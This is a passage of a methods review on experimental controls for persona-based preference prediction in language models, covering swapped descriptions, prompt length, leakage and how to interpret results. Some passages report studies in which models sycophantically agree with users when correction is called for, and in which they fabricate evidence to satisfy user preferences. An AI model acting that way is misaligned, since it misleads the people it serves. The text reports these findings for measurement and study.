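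Both models predicted worse with the shuffled reviews than with the scores alone, so a longer prompt containing film criticism can't by itself explain the original gain.

Besides removing information, the shuffle can introduce contradictions. A score of nine out of ten may now appear next to a complaint about a dull plot, which may lead a model to false conclusions about the person. Some of the drop could come from these contradictions. A milder control would use another person's review of the same film with the same score, which would keep the prompt consistent and remove only the individual's reasons.

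Ryu and Yanaka shuffled only the reviews and did not swap the general "I like" descriptions between people. Those descriptions usually made predictions worse, and a swap would have shown whether this was because of their content or because they added more text to the prompt.

### Matched and random replacements compared

*Less Is Personal* measures how much the choice of control matters. It swaps the past records in the prompt, but the same question applies to swapping a description. Each record pairs a situation with what the user did in it, such as an article with the headline the user wrote for it. Another person's record may also help, because it shows the model what a headline should look like.

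For the matched control, the researchers replaced a user's record with another user's record from the same task, choosing one similar in content, length, date and relevance to the current request. They did not match on what the users had done, because two users who also acted alike would probably share the preference under study, and swapping their records would hide its effect.

Qwen3.5-9B made the predictions on six tasks, including rating products and writing headlines. The table gives an overall quality index, set to 100 for the user's own records, and the gain over a prompt without records. The gain is the increase in the average per-token log-probability of the correct output.

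| Records in the prompt | Quality | Gain over no records | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 100.0 | 0.041 | 100% |
| Similar records from other users | 99.1 | 0.024 | 59% |
| Situations paired with the wrong actions | 98.7 | 0.018 | 44% |
| Random records from other users | 98.5 | 0.012 | 29% |
| Another user's entire profile | 98.0 | 0.005 | 12% |

Similar records from strangers kept more than half of the gain. With only the random control, a researcher would attribute 71% of the gain to the user's individual behaviour, but the matched control reduces that to 41%. Even a stranger's entire profile was slightly better than no records.

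The third row shows the result of scrambling the history so that each situation is no longer paired with what the user did there. This reduced performance more than substituting a similar stranger's intact records. The model apparently relied heavily on how actions fit situations, which a general description may leave out.

The differences in quality are small, and the table has no margins of error. The matched control also covers only the 87.5% of records that each had three close enough replacements. The excluded records may include the user's most unusual behaviour, in which case the control understates how much depends on the individual. But the replacements were close matches, differing from the originals by an average of about 0.04 standard deviations on the matching variables, compared with 0.18 for random records.

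*Less Is Personal* also includes a negative control, a test that should find no effect if the method is sound. The researchers reassigned the labels showing which user owns each record and left the records unchanged. If ownership is random, a user's "own" records are no more personal than anyone else's, so any remaining advantage over matched replacements would come from the matching procedure.

The published result is hard to interpret. With permuted owners, the gain fell to 0.011, about the same as with random records. The prompt doesn't include a record's owner, so relabelling alone couldn't have changed the prediction. The permutation must have changed which records reached the prompt, which makes it another kind of swap. The table doesn't report the useful figure, which is the difference between "own" and matched records after relabelling. That difference should be close to zero.

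### Profiles of the wrong country

Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, tested swapped descriptions of countries rather than of individuals. They asked language models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, for example the young or the old. For each of 20 countries, they drew four short profiles from the World Values Survey, one for each of three age groups and one for the whole country. They put each profile in a separate prompt and combined the results. They scored each model by the distance between its preferences and those of the country's people, so lower scores are better.

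They then gave every country the wrong profiles, taken either from a random other country or from the most distant country available. With the smaller of two Qwen2.5 models, the distance was 0.423 without any profile, 0.356 with the right profiles, 0.357 with random ones and 0.359 with the most distant ones. The wrong profiles reduced the distance almost as much as the right ones.

The larger model was more sensitive, with distances of 0.395, 0.412 and 0.416. In each of the four combinations of model and swap, the right profiles scored better in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries, and chance would give about 10. The average difference was clearly above zero only for the larger model with the most distant profiles.

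One reason the wrong profiles helped is that the scoring favours less extreme preferences. Making the smaller model's answers less confident reduced its distance to about 0.36 without any profile, although the researchers had to use the human data to choose how much to adjust them. A profile that makes a model less certain can therefore improve its score whichever country it describes.

Dao-Sy and colleagues also ran a permutation placebo. They kept the predictions fixed, but compared each country's predictions with the preferences of people in a randomly assigned other country, and repeated this 1,000 times. If the predictions capture what is distinctive about each country, the true pairing should give a smaller average distance than nearly all the random ones. The p-value is the share of random pairings that do at least as well as the true one.

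The p-value was between about 0.75 and 1.00, meaning that at least three quarters of the random pairings matched or beat the true one. This was also true of the model without profiles. A model that gave identical answers for every country would also get a p-value of 1, because every pairing would give the same average. The predictions had moved closer to human preferences in general, but the way they varied between countries did not follow how people's preferences varied.

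The placebo needs no new predictions. It would work for individuals if many people judged the same comparisons. The researcher would score the predictions made for Nora against other people's choices. If the predictions matched their choices as well as hers, her description would have helped only by conveying common tastes.

A swap can also change a single sentence. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) studies language models that stand in for respondents to a European survey. One test replaces the country in each respondent's profile with a wrong one but keeps details such as age, education and politics. If answers differ between countries only because the respondents differ in those details, changing the country should not change the answers.

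Small corruptions like this can fail if another part of the text reveals the original. When the study compares profiles with and without the country, it omits the respondent's region code from both, because the region code begins with the country code. Likewise, if "short" were changed to "long" in Nora's description, a predictor could still work out what she wants from "little patience for background".

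### Choices that the description should not affect

A description may also influence predictions it has no bearing on. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) described a user as either liking or avoiding risk, then asked a model whether the user would pick a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. They measured how much the probability of each case changed between the two descriptions, and counted a shift above 0.15 as a failure to keep the choice of case separate from the user's attitude to risk.

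When the description doesn't mention colour, a shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because people who like risk might also like bright colours. The researchers therefore tested two further versions, one stating a colour preference and one stating that the user had none. They also built 477 synthetic test settings in which risk had no effect on the unrelated choice.

Stating a preference almost eliminated shifts in the unrelated choice, which occurred in 0 to 3.6% of the settings across five models. When the prompt said that the user had no preference, the choice shifted in 37.7 to 76.3% of the settings, and in 51 to 81% on 160 newly written questions. These shifts nearly always went in the same direction as when the prompt left the preference out, so the models seem to have kept applying the same association.

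The effect varied by topic and model. On a choice between equally vivid reds and blues, two models almost never shifted, while two others shifted on more than 80% of the items.

When Ren and colleagues asked the models about the user's colour preference, they correctly answered that the user had none. Yet in a simulated investment task, colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of risk preference by 25.5 percentage points. Asking a predictor to repeat a description is therefore a poor check on how it uses that description.

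This also affects the choice of control text. A neutral-sounding description such as "This person has no particular preferences" may not cancel what the predictor infers from the rest of the prompt. Test cases unrelated to the description can show when it has too much influence. If Nora's taste for short answers changes the prediction of which phone case she will buy, the predictor may have found a real correlation or applied a stereotype, and her actual choices would show which.

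### Separating the person from the conversation

If a prompt contains both an earlier conversation and a description, swapping both at once can't show which one mattered. A better design varies them independently. For example, Nora's description could appear with her own conversation, a stranger's conversation, neutral text or nothing, and a stranger's description could appear with the same four options.

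Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two in a study of sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree, each in the voice of a synthetic user. Fourteen models answered the messages after seeing that user's profile, a conversation with a user, generic text or nothing.

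Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations also raised it, even when they came from a different user, so some of the effect depended on having any personal conversation in the prompt. Prompt length can't explain these increases, because a long analytical text lowered the rate slightly. The profile had its largest effect when placed immediately before the message, so a control text should go in exactly the same place as the description it replaces.

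These results concern how models answer, but a similar tendency could distort predictions of people's choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also graded 12,759 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of them, less agreeable in 19.8%, and equally agreeable in the rest. A predictor that picked the more agreeable answer and guessed on ties would be right 54.3% of the time without any information about the user.

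If any personal description makes a predictor favour agreeable answers, a mismatched description could raise accuracy on such data by the same few points as a matched one. Most of the gains that Ryan and colleagues found when they added personas to histories were about that size.

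## Matching the length of the prompt

A description takes up space in the prompt that could hold more of a person's earlier choices. Suppose Nora's history contains ten choices of 400 tokens each (tokens are the words and word fragments a language model reads). Adding a 400-token description lengthens the prompt from 4,000 tokens to 4,400. If predictions improve, adding an eleventh choice instead might have improved them just as much.

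### Three budgets

Two conditions can differ in how much text the predictor receives, how many choices the writer or predictor has observed, and how much computation went into the description. Matching one usually leaves the others unequal.

Suppose one predictor gets Nora's ten choices and another gets a description based on the same ten. The evidence is equal, but the history has 4,000 tokens and the description has 400. An experimenter could match the lengths by basing a 4,000-token description on a hundred choices, but that description would use ten times as much evidence as the history.

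Differences in computation are easy to overlook because they aren't visible in the prompt. The combined condition of Ryan and colleagues uses two rounds of ten attempts for each user, and the history-only condition uses one. With ten training choices and four validation choices, each attempt can take 14 calls to the model. The combined condition therefore needs up to 281 calls, including one to write the persona, while the history-only condition needs up to 140. Ryan and colleagues found that more attempts improved accuracy, but stopped at ten to limit the running time. Giving the history-only condition twenty attempts would have roughly matched the computation.

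The extra computation matters less for a service that writes Nora's description once and makes a thousand predictions from it, because writing the description adds less than a third of a call per prediction. But a researcher testing whether the description itself helps has to rule out the possibility that extra computation on the history would help as much.

### Two ways to match the text

An experimenter can fix either the total length of the prompt or the history in it:

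| Design | Without the description | With the description | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed total (4,000 tokens) | Ten choices | Nine choices and the description | What should go into a limited prompt? |
| Fixed history (ten choices) | Ten choices and 400 tokens of filler | Ten choices and the description | Does the description's content add anything? |

The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions about the same description. Suppose the predictor's accuracy is 62.0% with ten choices, 61.8% with nine choices and the description, 61.5% with ten choices and filler, and 62.5% with ten choices and the description. With ten choices, accuracy is one percentage point higher with the description than with filler, so the description's content is useful. But a designer limited to 4,000 tokens should leave it out, because the tenth choice improves accuracy slightly more.

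Half of that point comes from the filler's harm, so a fixed-history experiment also needs a condition with the unpadded history, as does an experiment with a mismatched description.

If the prompt length is fixed, the experimenter has to decide which choice to drop to make room for the description, and whether the writer of the description may still read that choice. If the writer reads all ten choices, the description can include some of what the dropped choice revealed. Letting the writer read all ten is closer to practice, since a service can store more choices than it puts in a prompt. Dropping the least relevant choice may not make predictions worse. In the survey experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the predictor did better with the eight most relevant answers than with all of them.

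A fixed total prompt length makes sense when something limits the prompt, such as a small context window or the price of each prediction. If the whole history fits comfortably, the fixed-history design is more useful.

### Three hundred characters against nine thousand

Ryu and Yanaka found that general descriptions predicted ratings worse than scored reviews did, but the descriptions were much shorter. They capped each description at 300 characters. In their data, film plots average 1,142 characters and film reviews 753, so the plots and reviews for five films total about 9,500 characters, nearly 32 times the cap. The ratio is about 30 for books and 19 for recipes.

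The description-only comparison therefore changes both the form and the amount of information. A general description of 300 characters predicted worse than five full examples, but it might still be more informative per character.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in personal information, because about 60% of the film history is plots, which describe the films and not the person. The five reviews alone still come to about 3,800 characters, or 12.5 times the cap.

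The cap was reasonable because the human self-descriptions that Ryu and Yanaka wanted to imitate were about as short. Shortening the history to match would be difficult because the average plot alone is longer than 300 characters. They did test histories of one and three items, but a single film with its plot and review still averages 1,895 characters. It would be easier to lengthen the description, for example to 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000 characters. If accuracy stopped improving early, the description's form would more likely be the problem than its length.

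Some evidence suggests that a few hundred characters of review text can improve predictions. Ryu and Yanaka tested two models on a set of books with short reviews, where five reviews averaged 424 characters in total. Both models predicted better with these reviews than with scores alone, at least when the models first wrote an imaginary review of the new book. That writing step may account for some of the gain.

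Length is much less likely to explain the losses in the combined condition, because adding 300 characters to a 9,500-character history lengthens it by only about 3%.

### How many choices a description is worth

A description that displaces earlier choices from the prompt has to add more accuracy than those choices would have. Results from Ryan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much. With Llama 3.3 70B on Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional choice, over histories of 2 to 15 choices. At that rate, a description that displaces one choice would have to add more than about 0.8 points, and one that displaces three, more than about 2.4.

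The 70B model gained nothing there from the persona, so giving up even one choice for it would probably have been a mistake. The 8B model's uncertain gain of 2.8 points would make up for losing three choices if the same loss per choice applied to that model.

The accuracy lost by displacing a choice from the prompt is uncertain. Each extra choice was available to the whole method, including the writer, so the 0.8 points reflect the benefit of both observing the choice and having it in the prompt. Displacing a choice that the writer has already read might reduce accuracy by less. The mix of users also changed with history length, because only people with at least 15 choices could supply a history of 15, and these frequent users may be easier to predict. On PRISM, accuracy did not rise in the same way, perhaps because many of a user's choices there come from the same few conversations.

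The value profile experiment allows another estimate, because Sorensen and colleagues trained copies of the predictor on up to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 ratings. The usable information in a profile can therefore be compared with that in each number of ratings. The table shows how many ratings each writer's profiles matched. The second column gives an estimate of how many ratings the writer read, based on the dataset's size and how the researchers divided it.

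| Dataset | Ratings the writer read, on average | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 37 | 8 | just over 8 | 2 to 4 |
| Hate speech | 21 | 4 to 8 | 1 to 2 | under 1 |
| DICES | 203 | 4 to 8 | none | none |
| ValuePrism | 22 | just over 16 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 |
| Habermas | 6 | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| PRISM | 3 | more than all available | more than all available | more than all available |

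On the four large datasets, a Gemini profile predicted as well as between 4 and about 16 ratings. It did worst relative to the number of ratings it was based on in DICES, where Gemini read about 200 ratings and the resulting profile predicted no better than eight of them. The results for Habermas and PRISM are too noisy to estimate how many ratings a profile matches. PRISM has fewer than six ratings per person in this experiment, so even the copy allowed up to eight usually got about three.

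These rates are measured in ratings, not tokens. A profile that matches eight ratings saves space only if it uses fewer tokens than they do. That is easier on DICES, where each rating concerns a whole conversation, than on OpinionQA, where each concerns one survey question.

The value of a displaced rating also depends on how many others remain. On OpinionQA, the first rating added 0.023 nats of usable information, the fifth to eighth about 0.009 each, and the seventeenth to thirty-second about 0.001 each. A profile that takes the space of four ratings therefore displaces about 0.036 nats from a history of eight but only about 0.004 from a history of 32, although it may also have less to add to the longer history.

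Like any comparison of separate scores, the exchange rate can't settle whether a profile would add anything to the ratings it matches.

### Length and position

Filler can lower accuracy by making the prompt longer and by separating the description from the test case. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied this with PrefEval, a benchmark of 1,000 preferences, each expressed in three ways. In the simplest version, a user states a preference in one sentence, such as a dislike of jazz. After a stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks a question to which a generic answer would probably be wrong, such as what to do in New Orleans.

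One version of the test resembles preference prediction, because the model picks which of four answers suits the user. With about 200 tokens in the prompt, two Claude 3 models picked correctly 95% and 92% of the time. With 84,000 tokens, their accuracy fell to 53% and 46%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Those prompts did not tell the model to use the preference, but a preference-prediction prompt normally does. A fairer comparison is the condition in which Zhao and colleagues reminded the model, before the question, to consider what the user had said. With this reminder, the two Claude models still scored 96% and 92% at 3,000 tokens, and 82% and 76% at 84,000. Accuracy fell much faster for two Llama 3 models, from 98% and 94% at 200 tokens to 76% and 59% at 3,000, which is less text than Nora's ten choices.

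The effect also varied widely between models when they wrote recommendations instead of choosing from a list. On questions about restaurants for travellers, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the reminder respected the preference 91% of the time at about 3,000 tokens and 5% at 103,000. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 98% at both lengths. All these models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how much filler hurts current models, but they show that the same filler can badly hurt one predictor without hurting another.

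PrefEval can't separate length from position because the preference comes at the start and the question at the end, with every added token increasing the distance between them. An experiment could separate length and position by keeping the amount of filler constant and moving the description. For Nora, the description could come before her ten choices or directly before the test case. If it helped only in the second position, a researcher who had tested only the first might wrongly conclude that the description contained nothing useful.

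Training may reduce the problem. Zhao and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on conversations with up to ten unrelated exchanges between preference and question. On topics absent from the training data, the trained model followed preferences better than the untrained model did, even when the untrained model used retrieval, which finds relevant earlier messages and repeats them in the prompt. The benefit extended to conversations with 70 exchanges. A long history may therefore hurt a separately trained predictor less than a prompted one.

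Not all added text has the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues inserted preferences on other topics into a long conversation, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the original preference more often. Even contradictory preferences helped, as long as the original came later. The researchers suggest that repeated stated preferences draw the model's attention to all of them. If so, a stranger's description of the same length may help the predictor use the person's own history better, which means it isn't neutral padding.

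## Testing on contexts absent from the history

According to the distance hypothesis, a description adds more as test cases get further from the person's earlier choices. Nora's history includes her choice about red wine on a cotton shirt. If the test case is about coffee on a wool jumper, the predictor can pick the answer that looks more like the one she preferred, without inferring why she preferred it. A question about free buses resembles none of her earlier choices, so the predictor has to infer a general criterion from choices about stains and train tickets, unless a description states that criterion.

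The trend can't continue indefinitely, because a criterion may stop applying in distant contexts. The table shows an invented example in which a predictor that follows the description is right 90% of the time where the criterion applies and 50% of the time elsewhere.

| Test cases | Share where the criterion applies | History only | Combined | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar questions | 95% | 86% | 88% | +2 |
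| New topic | 80% | 70% | 82% | +12 |
| New domain | 20% | 52% | 58% | +6 |

An experiment at a single distance would find a gain of 2, 12 or 6 points but not show how the gain changes with distance, so a good design measures the added value at several distances. The decline at the far end may be steeper for derived descriptions, because a writer that has read only about errands has to guess what Nora wants from an answer about politics, whereas Nora can state it herself.

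Showing that a description adds more value as test contexts get further from the history takes more data than showing that it adds any. If the margin of error is 3 points at each of two distances and the samples are independent, the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points. The same people should also supply the test cases at every distance. Otherwise, the far cases may come mostly from people with unusually varied interests, who may be harder to predict at any distance.

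### From a new item to a later period

Experimenters can hold out four kinds of context, listed here roughly in order of difficulty:

| Held out | Test case for Nora | What the predictor can still copy |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Getting coffee out of a wool jumper | The form of an answer she liked to a similar question |
| Topic | Whether buses should be free | The general style of answers she liked |
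| Domain | Which of two news stories she will open | Perhaps some broad interests |
| Period | Two chatbot answers, three years later | Whatever has stayed the same |

A later period comes last because Nora may have changed, and neither her old choices nor an old description would reflect that. But a later test isn't always harder. For example, a question about coffee stains asked a week after the one about wine is easy. To measure the effect of time, an experimenter should therefore keep the topics and domain constant.

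Many datasets don't allow the harder tests. According to *HORIZON* (2026), a benchmark for predicting user behaviour, common alternatives such as MovieLens (film ratings) and MIND (news clicks) cover a single domain or a short period. *HORIZON* uses data on 35 million items and joins each Amazon user's reviews from all product categories into one sequence. Such sequences could supply near and far test cases for the same person.

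Sorensen and colleagues tested their predictor on raters absent from its training data, which shows whether it had learned to use profiles of people in general. Each rater's test items could still closely resemble that rater's own earlier ones, so this split doesn't test whether a criterion transfers to new contexts. If an experiment changes both the people and the domain, a fall in accuracy could come from either. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) report results for unseen users and unseen domains separately in *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization*.

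### How the history can give away the answer

A test case may look new even though its answer follows from the history. Suppose Nora ranks four answers to the question about buses, with A best, then B, C and D, which yields six pairs. If the experimenter splits these pairs at random between the history and the test set, the history may contain A over B and B over C, while A over C is a test case. The predictor can infer the third preference from the other two without knowing what Nora values.

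If three of the six pairs go into the history at random and the other three into the test, the history logically determines about 22% of the test pairs on average. A predictor that gets those right and guesses the rest will be right 61% of the time. The 70B Llama model achieved about the same accuracy with real histories on Chatbot Arena.

This leak makes the history look more informative and the description less useful. A description can't improve predictions that are already certain. If it raises accuracy by five points on the other 78% of the pairs, the measured gain across all pairs is only 3.9 points.

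Conversations can leak information in other ways. If a chat continues from the answer the person preferred, a later turn reveals the earlier choice. Several turns may also concern the same question, so an opinion expressed in one can reveal the preferred answer in the next. Putting all the pairs from a conversation in either the history or the test prevents both leaks. For a new-topic test, the history must contain no conversations on that topic.

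Ryan and colleagues' benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, could in principle have the ranking leak. PRISM users scored several answers per turn, and the researchers paired all the answers within a turn, excluding pairs whose scores differed by less than 10%. After further filtering, the average query has only about 1.5 pairs, so at most about a quarter of the queries can have the three pairs that the inference requires.

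The researchers split each user's data by time into history, validation and test blocks to avoid leakage, but they don't specify whether a cut can fall inside a conversation. This matters because the history takes the first half of the data and the median PRISM user has five conversations, so the cut could fall inside the third.

Even if cuts fall inside conversations, the validation block separates the choices available for the prompt from the test cases. For a median user, this block contains about four pairs, roughly the length of an average conversation. A conversation would have to span the whole block to have pairs in both the prompt and the test. Serious leakage therefore seems unlikely, and the conversation labels in the data would show any that occurred.

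Models can also identify the correct answer from the options alone. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 100 synthetic users in *Towards Natural Personalization* and suspected that models could pass its four-option questions by spotting the odd one out. If a user dislikes something, all three wrong options may contain it, so the right one stands out. When the models had to judge a single option as suitable or unsuitable, their scores were typically lower and closer to chance. A no-information condition would reveal this shortcut, because a model could use it without knowing anything about the user.

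Finally, an item absent from the history may still have been in the model's training data. Ryu and Yanaka warn that some of their models had knowledge cutoffs after the test data was published and may have memorized parts of it. Testing on items released after the cutoff avoids this problem.

### Writing the description before the test

A writer should finish the description before it is given any test items. If it is told that the next question is about free buses, it can leave out the stains and speculate about Nora's politics. The description is then partly a prediction about that question, and the history-only condition offers no comparable chance to prepare one.

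Liu and colleagues' method for creating training examples shows how closely a writer can fit a description to future choices. Their writer reads a history and a later pair of items, without seeing which item the person chose, and summarizes the preferences relevant to that pair. The researchers discard the summary if a predictor using it gets the choice wrong, and another model merges the remaining summaries into one. This is a reasonable way to teach a writer what to look for, but a test description produced this way would contain information about the answers. Their trained writer sees only the history at test time.

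*MIRROR* (2026), a method for training personalized writing models, has a writer summarize a user's past texts without seeing the correct answer for the current task. The writer's prompt does describe the task, which is harmless when the task stays the same. In a new-domain test, however, even the domain's name could help the writer tailor the summary to that domain.

People who write their own descriptions should also write them before the test, as Sanner and colleagues' participants did. If those participants had rated the test films first, their descriptions might have summarized their reactions to those films.

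Some systems write a new description for every request. An experimenter can test such a system fairly by letting the history-only predictor also reason about the history with access to the question.

### Films unlike those in the history

Ryu and Yanaka used text embeddings to measure how similar each new film was to the five in the person's history. They then compared the more similar films with the less similar ones, using 351 cases in each set.

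The models did better on the similar films. But on the dissimilar films, adding the person's reviews to the earlier scores raised the rank correlation for all eight models, significantly so in the statistical sense for all five open models. It also reduced the errors for seven of the eight. Several models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, predicted ratings of dissimilar films better when given the reviews than they predicted ratings of similar films without them.

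A person's reviews of a few films can therefore help predict their ratings of quite different ones. But this result concerns reviews of particular items, and Ryu and Yanaka report the effect of general descriptions only for each dataset as a whole. The distance hypothesis also predicts a larger gain on the dissimilar films than on the similar ones. Ryu and Yanaka plot the scores for both sets but don't conclude which gained more. Both sets consist of films, so even the dissimilar ones are at most a new topic.

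For 183 of the 702 films, the new rating was higher or lower than all five scores in the history. Averaging a person's earlier scores cannot produce such a rating. The language models sometimes predicted one, and in most cases reviews increased the share of these predictions that were right. The models still missed most of the ratings outside the earlier range.

### Carrying preferences to another domain

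The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing the hypothesis because it includes predictions within and across domains. They trained a recommender, TALLRec, on raw histories, and it predicted news choices from earlier news clicks with 82.0% accuracy. A predictor that used their trained writer's summaries of those clicks reached 71.4%. When the history consisted of choices between dialogue answers instead, TALLRec's accuracy on news choices fell to 49.9%, which is chance, while the predictor that used summaries reached 74.9%.

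The reversal is hard to interpret because TALLRec and the model given the summaries are different predictors. TALLRec may have failed because the mixture of domains was unfamiliar, not because the raw history was uninformative. A fairer test would also run the model given the summaries on the raw history alone.

Summaries of dialogue choices predicted news choices better than summaries of news clicks did, which is also odd, although the two tests may have used different cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that conversations provide finer-grained feedback on topics that the two domains share. If they assembled the cross-domain users by matching people on topic, the matching accounts for some of the transfer. The results also depended on which model wrote the summaries. Those by Qwen3-8B, the base model for their trained writer, reached only 57.9%. No method did much better than chance at predicting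 dialogue choices from news clicks.

The streaming experiment by Sabouri and colleagues gives some independent support. Written summaries beat averages for users who later watched only new things, although popularity may explain part of that result.

*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) uses real conversations from two people to study transfer between tasks. In one example, a user corrects a product analysis because it focuses on market share instead of who uses the product and how. Six weeks later, the user asks about a different product without repeating this preference. Yang and Liu collected 66 such cases and gave three models the new request alone, with the earlier dialogue, or with a preference that the model had extracted from that dialogue.

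Another model graded how far the answers followed the preference, on a scale from 0 to 2. The full dialogue raised the average by 0.20 points and the extracted preference raised it by 0.24. Compared directly, the extracted preference scored 0.03 points higher than the full dialogue, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09. It scored higher for two models and lower for the third.

These results don't show an advantage for descriptions in a new task, but the experiment had no near condition for comparison and no condition with both inputs. The cases also favoured any input that stated the preference, because the two users had selected ones where it should improve the answer. None of the cases involved a preference that no longer applied. All three models scored lower when told to use the extracted preference only when it was relevant.

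A description might still be safer than a raw history. Wang and colleagues argue that raw histories can carry topics and wording from the old domain into the new one, where they don't belong. Their method therefore summarizes the user's preferences as text and represents the conventions of the new domain separately. On the HiCUPID benchmark, it reduced the loss in win rate across domains by 47.9% compared with the best competing method. That figure also includes the effect of a new training procedure, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the summary.

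Yang and Liu's results give little support to this argument. The share of answers with fabricated evidence was 5.8% without the earlier dialogue, 10.1% with it and 10.4% with the extracted preference. If copying from the dialogue had caused most of the increase, the increase should have been smaller with the extracted preference. The models may instead have fabricated evidence to satisfy preferences for detailed support.

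Guo and colleagues tested whether models can extend a user's preference to a related one. For example, a user who wants cruelty-free, environmentally friendly cosmetics may want similar cleaning products. The history contained only the original preference, and all seven models wrote less suitable answers to questions about the related preference than to questions about the original. With a reminder to consider the user's preferences, five of them scored higher on the related preferences than they had on the original ones without it. Part of the difficulty was evidently that the models failed to use the history without a reminder. An experiment that varies the distance between the history and the test context should therefore give the same reminder in the history-only and combined conditions.

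### Testing a description as it ages

Average performance across nine benchmarks was 73.2% when Liu and colleagues had their writer update an old summary with each new batch of choices, and 75.1% when the writer read the whole history at once. The comparison measures what is lost by keeping a summary in place of the older choices. It doesn't test an old description on later behaviour, because the updates include the recent choices.

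An experimenter could fix Nora's history and description on one date, then predict her choices a month, a year and three years later. A further condition could let her revise the description before each test. If the revisions improved the predictions, the experimenter would also need to try adding her recent choices to the history, because they might reveal the same change.

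## How to read a gain, a tie or a loss against history alone

The same gain, tie or loss against history alone can have several causes. Readers can narrow them down by checking how well the predictor does with a stranger's description instead of the person's own, and whether the description was derived from the person's history or stated by the person.

| Combined condition against history alone | With a stranger's description instead | Conclusion if derived | Conclusion if stated |
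|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Just as good | General prompt effect: any such text helps | The same |
| Better | Not as good | The description makes the history easier to use | The description probably adds new information, and may also make the history easier to use |
| Equal | Equal | The description is redundant or ignored, or accuracy is at its ceiling | The same, or the description is too vague to use |
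| Equal | Worse | The predictor uses the description but gains nothing from it, probably because the history was enough | The description repeats the history, or its right and wrong parts cancel out |
| Worse | Just as bad | The text distracts the predictor, displaces useful choices, or fits the person no better than a stranger's would | The same |
| Worse | Not as bad | The writer misread the history, or the predictor applies the description too widely | The person misjudged their own taste, or the predictor applies the description too widely |
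| Worse | Even worse | The description fits the person, but the harm from adding it is greater than the benefit | The same |

These conclusions require enough data to tell a gain, a tie and a loss apart.

### What a gain can mean

If a stranger's description produces part of the gain, only the rest can depend on the person. Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, ran a similar check on video question answering. Replacing a model that processes only images with one that also processes sound raised accuracy on questions about musical performances by 15.1 points. The new model kept 92% of that gain with the soundtrack silenced and 69% with another video's soundtrack, so most of the gain came from changing the model.

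The sound's measured contribution depends on the control. Accuracy with the right soundtrack was 1.3 points higher than with silence, but 4.7 points higher than with the wrong soundtrack, which misled the model. In a preference experiment, the history-only condition corresponds to silence, and the stranger's description corresponds to the wrong soundtrack.

If predictions improve only with the person's own derived description, and its writer read nothing that the predictor lacks, the gain shows that the description made the history easier to use. A gain from a stated description may come from easier use of the history, new information or both. To separate the two, an experimenter can add a condition with the history and a good derived description. If the stated description improves predictions more, the difference probably comes from something the person knew and the history didn't show.

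A combined prompt may also beat history alone only because the history lowered accuracy and the description offset that loss. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave reward models a profile containing the user's past questions and accompanying accounts. The models chose between answers less accurately with these raw profiles than with no profile. When a trained model turned the profiles into criteria for the current question, accuracy returned to the no-profile level and often rose above it. The criteria replaced the profile, so this wasn't a combined condition, but a similar recovery could occur in one. To count as an improvement, a combined prompt should therefore beat the no-information condition as well as history alone.

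### Four causes of a tie

Suppose the predictor gets 62% of Nora's test cases right with her ten choices, and still 62% when her description is added. Each possible cause calls for a different extra condition:

| Cause | Extra condition | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Two of the ten choices, with and without the description | The description helps when the history is short |
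| Ignored description | All ten choices and a reversed description | The predictions don't change |
| Ceiling | Nora makes some of the test choices again | The predictor is about as accurate as her consistency allows |
| Too little data | An input already known to help | The experiment fails to detect its effect |

The ceiling can be estimated from the repeated choices. If Nora follows her criterion with probability a, independently each time, two choices between the same answers agree with probability r = a² + (1 − a)². The highest accuracy that a predictor can reach is then

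$$a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2r-1}}{2}.$$

If a person's repeated choices agree 82% of the time, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 90%, so a predictor at 62% has plenty of room to improve. The repeat has to come late enough that the person doesn't remember their first answer.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses both inputs known to have an effect and a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For preference prediction, the null test would be a second run of the history-only condition. If the two history-only runs differ by two points, a two-point gain from adding a description is weak evidence that the description helps.

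In Lin's audit, no method for selecting video frames clearly beat evenly spaced frames. The evenly spaced frames may already have shown enough, or the model may have been unable to use better ones, and Lin's experiments don't separate these explanations. A tie with history alone has the same two possible explanations: the description may repeat what the history already shows, or the model may ignore it.

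Before blaming the description, an experimenter should confirm that it reached the prompt and try it in more than one position. Two of Lin's other findings suggest these checks. Some runs that were supposed to add speech transcripts added no text, because nobody had made the transcripts. In other runs, a transcript placed before the question raised accuracy by 4.4 points, but the same transcript placed after it raised accuracy by only 1.6 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

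### Three causes of a loss

Suppose the predictor scores 62% with Nora's ten choices but 59% with nine choices and a description. Two more conditions can divide the loss between distraction, the content of the description and the displaced choice:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Change | Cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten choices | 62% | | |
| Ten choices and neutral filler | 61% | −1 | Distraction |
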